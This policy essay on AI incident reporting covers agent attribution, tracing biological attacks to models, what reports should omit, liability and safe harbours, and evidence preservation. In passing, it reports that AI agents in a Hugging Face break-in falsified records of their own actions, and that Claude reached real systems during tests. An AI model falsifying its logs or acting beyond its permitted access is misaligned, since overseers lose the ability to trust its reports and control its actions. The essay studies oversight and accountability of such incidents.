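GovAI recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to tell whose agent took an action. Agents could, for example, carry an identifier that a website or victim could look up. This would have helped Hugging Face, provided the agents could not remove the identifier, and it might have alerted the Philadelphia police. It would help less with misuse, since a criminal has reason to hide where an agent came from. For those cases, it would probably be more useful for every developer to have a contact who must promptly search its records when a victim or agency sends technical traces of an attack. The developer could confirm or rule out a match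 without handing over anyone else's conversations.

Neither method works for an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, because no developer has records to search. Investigators would have to search the attacker's computer instead, if they could find it. Even a ban by the developer of a closed model may come too late. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to design a surveillance system, but the finished system ran on a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

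### Tracing an outbreak to a model

Doctors are likely to see the first evidence of a biological attack while trying to diagnose their patients. Many natural outbreaks also begin with a few people falling ill at about the same time, so doctors may have no reason to suspect a crime, let alone the use of an AI model.

In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants and made 751 people ill. Health officials first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant staff. Investigators established the real cause about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers and police searched the site. If a similar group had used a chatbot, investigators would probably have discovered the link to the model only when they examined the group's computers.

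Some origins stay in dispute much longer, as did the origin of the anthrax in the 2001 letters. A developer can't easily report that its model contributed to an attack while officials still disagree about whether an attack occurred.

The developer's records matter more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A company under cyberattack has its own logs and may notice the attack within days. The only warning of a biological attack may be a conversation between the attacker and a model, possibly months before anyone falls ill. If the developer overlooks that conversation and deletes it before the police find a suspect, investigators may never learn what help the model gave.

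### What a report on biological misuse should leave out

Officials deciding how urgently to respond to a suspected plot need to know who the customer is, what kind of help the customer wanted and whether the model gave it. They also need to know of any sign that the customer has training, equipment or accomplices, and what the developer has done so far. They can decide whether to send the police without reading the model's scientific answers.

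A report should leave out technical instructions, the details of any biological design, and the wording of any request that got past the safeguards. The developer can store the full conversation securely and show it to a few specialists in law enforcement and biosecurity who are cleared to read it. The initial report should stay general partly because California's emergency office may pass reports to other parts of government.

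Reports on cyberattacks can safely include more detail than reports on biological plots. Anthropic's September report includes technical traces of several operations, which security teams can use to search their own networks. This partly answers Kevin Beaumont's complaint about the company's 2025 report. Few people outside government could use the details of a biological plot to protect anyone, and a reader with bad intentions could learn from them.

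Some details of cyber incidents also need to stay private until someone has fixed the weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the Philadelphia tip, withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The company briefed the White House and notified each affected government agency. The police later confirmed their part publicly, but outsiders can't check the cases that nobody involved has confirmed.

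Secrecy limits what others can learn from an incident. Scientists did not publish a full account of the Oregon attack until 1997, partly because officials feared imitators, so for more than a decade most doctors had no detailed description of how a deliberate outbreak first appeared. AI developers need to know which kind of safeguard failed in another company's model, because their own models may have the same weakness. An agency could brief them confidentially and publish only the number of cases, the type of failure and what the developer changed. The public could then see whether companies were acting on reports, but would have to trust the agency's judgement of how serious each case was.

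### Why a candid report is risky for the company

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts against the company. This risk may even discourage companies from keeping records. A note from the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms from AI, warns that product liability could make it harder for companies to collect information on incidents.

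Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and penalties, and that hiding it would cost $60 million if it came out. Hiding it would be cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above one in three. Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report would lower that threshold only from 33.3% to 32.8%. Legal protection that halved the cost of reporting would lower it to about one in six. Better attribution would also encourage reporting by making exposure more likely.

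AI developers face legal risk. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

The Trump administration encouraged this approach at first. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) wrote in mid-October that the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That month the administration's task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan reported.

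The task force changed its approach in November. According to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, task force officials told federal agencies at a White House meeting on November 12 that their old standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. The account comes from an official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private. Newsroom America notes that the think tank CSIS also covered the task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

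A company should be cautious about relying on this advice. It concerns action by federal agencies after cyber incidents, so it would not stop California's attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Its effect on the FTC's investigation is also unclear, although the commission's chair helps lead the task force.

Justice Department guidance of December 3 offers companies a more modest incentive to report. Prosecutors can treat timely detection and self-reporting as strong evidence that a company's compliance programme works, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. Unplanned behaviour by a model doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. The guidance doesn't require companies to report or guarantee immunity to those that do.

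### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick that deters harm and compensates victims, and immunity as a carrot that could make companies more open. How much compensation victims lose depends on what the immunity covers.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows how broad liability protection can be. The bill, which OpenAI supported, would limit when people can sue developers over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, provided the company did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A company that met these conditions could be protected even if it never reported an incident promptly, and victims might have nobody to sue.

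A safe harbour, which legally protects companies that meet set conditions, can be narrow. CIRCIA stops courts from using a victim's incident report as evidence, but they can still use the underlying records. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a patient harmed in an attack could still sue and obtain the developer's logs. The developer would risk less by writing a frank report, because the report itself could not be used as evidence.

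GovAI recommends testing safe harbours through pilot schemes, which makes sense because nobody knows how much they would increase reporting. A pilot could protect only companies that report soon after discovery and preserve their evidence, and exclude those that knowingly ignored a danger. Officials could then check whether companies reported incidents sooner after discovering them. Wei and Heim also compare reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that have no regulatory role. NASA's aviation system shows that an agency that can't punish anyone may hear about more mistakes, but someone with the power to make a company act still has to learn of the serious ones.

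### Evidence and independent investigation

GovAI also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigations would depend on that data being preserved.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone collected network logs during the tests in which Claude reached real systems, and who was responsible for reviewing them. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the logs. The members also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity earlier, because Anthropic's first reply did not address that question.

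The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and keep logs that are hard to alter. Protection against tampering matters because some of the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified records of their own actions. The guidance is not mainly about misuse by customers, and keeping every customer conversation as evidence of misuse would create a huge store of private conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations on the normal schedule but keep those behind a confirmed case of misuse for several years, although this would not help if nobody had noticed the misuse before the conversations were deleted.

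The terms of the METR-led investigation of the Hugging Face break-in excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, which shows the limits of voluntary outside scrutiny. A mandatory investigation could cover both. It would also take time and expertise, so GovAI is right to limit it to serious events. Investigators of a biological case would need both security clearance and knowledge of AI, a combination few people have.

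### Following up and warning other companies

GovAI's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone check that they did, and that the whole industry learn from it. Without that check, an agency could receive an excellent report and still see the same failure a year later. For the attack on the water company, officials might ask the developer to show after three months that its safeguards now catch similar requests.

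Warning other developers quickly can also matter, because a customer who loses an account with one company can try another. Anthropic already does this in some cases, and told its counterparts when it found people developing weapons with several companies' products. Companies could share signs of a particular operation widely, but they need to be more careful with people's names. If one developer wrongly identifies a student as dangerous and the others all close the student's accounts, the student may never find out why. Developers should therefore share names only after a person has reviewed the evidence, and give customers a way to appeal.

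A shared database would help with less urgent lessons. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database where companies could report incidents, and that several research groups support the idea. Such a database could show that several developers had suffered the same failure, even if each had seen it only once. Cases of biological misuse would need a restricted section, or entries too general to help anyone repeat them.
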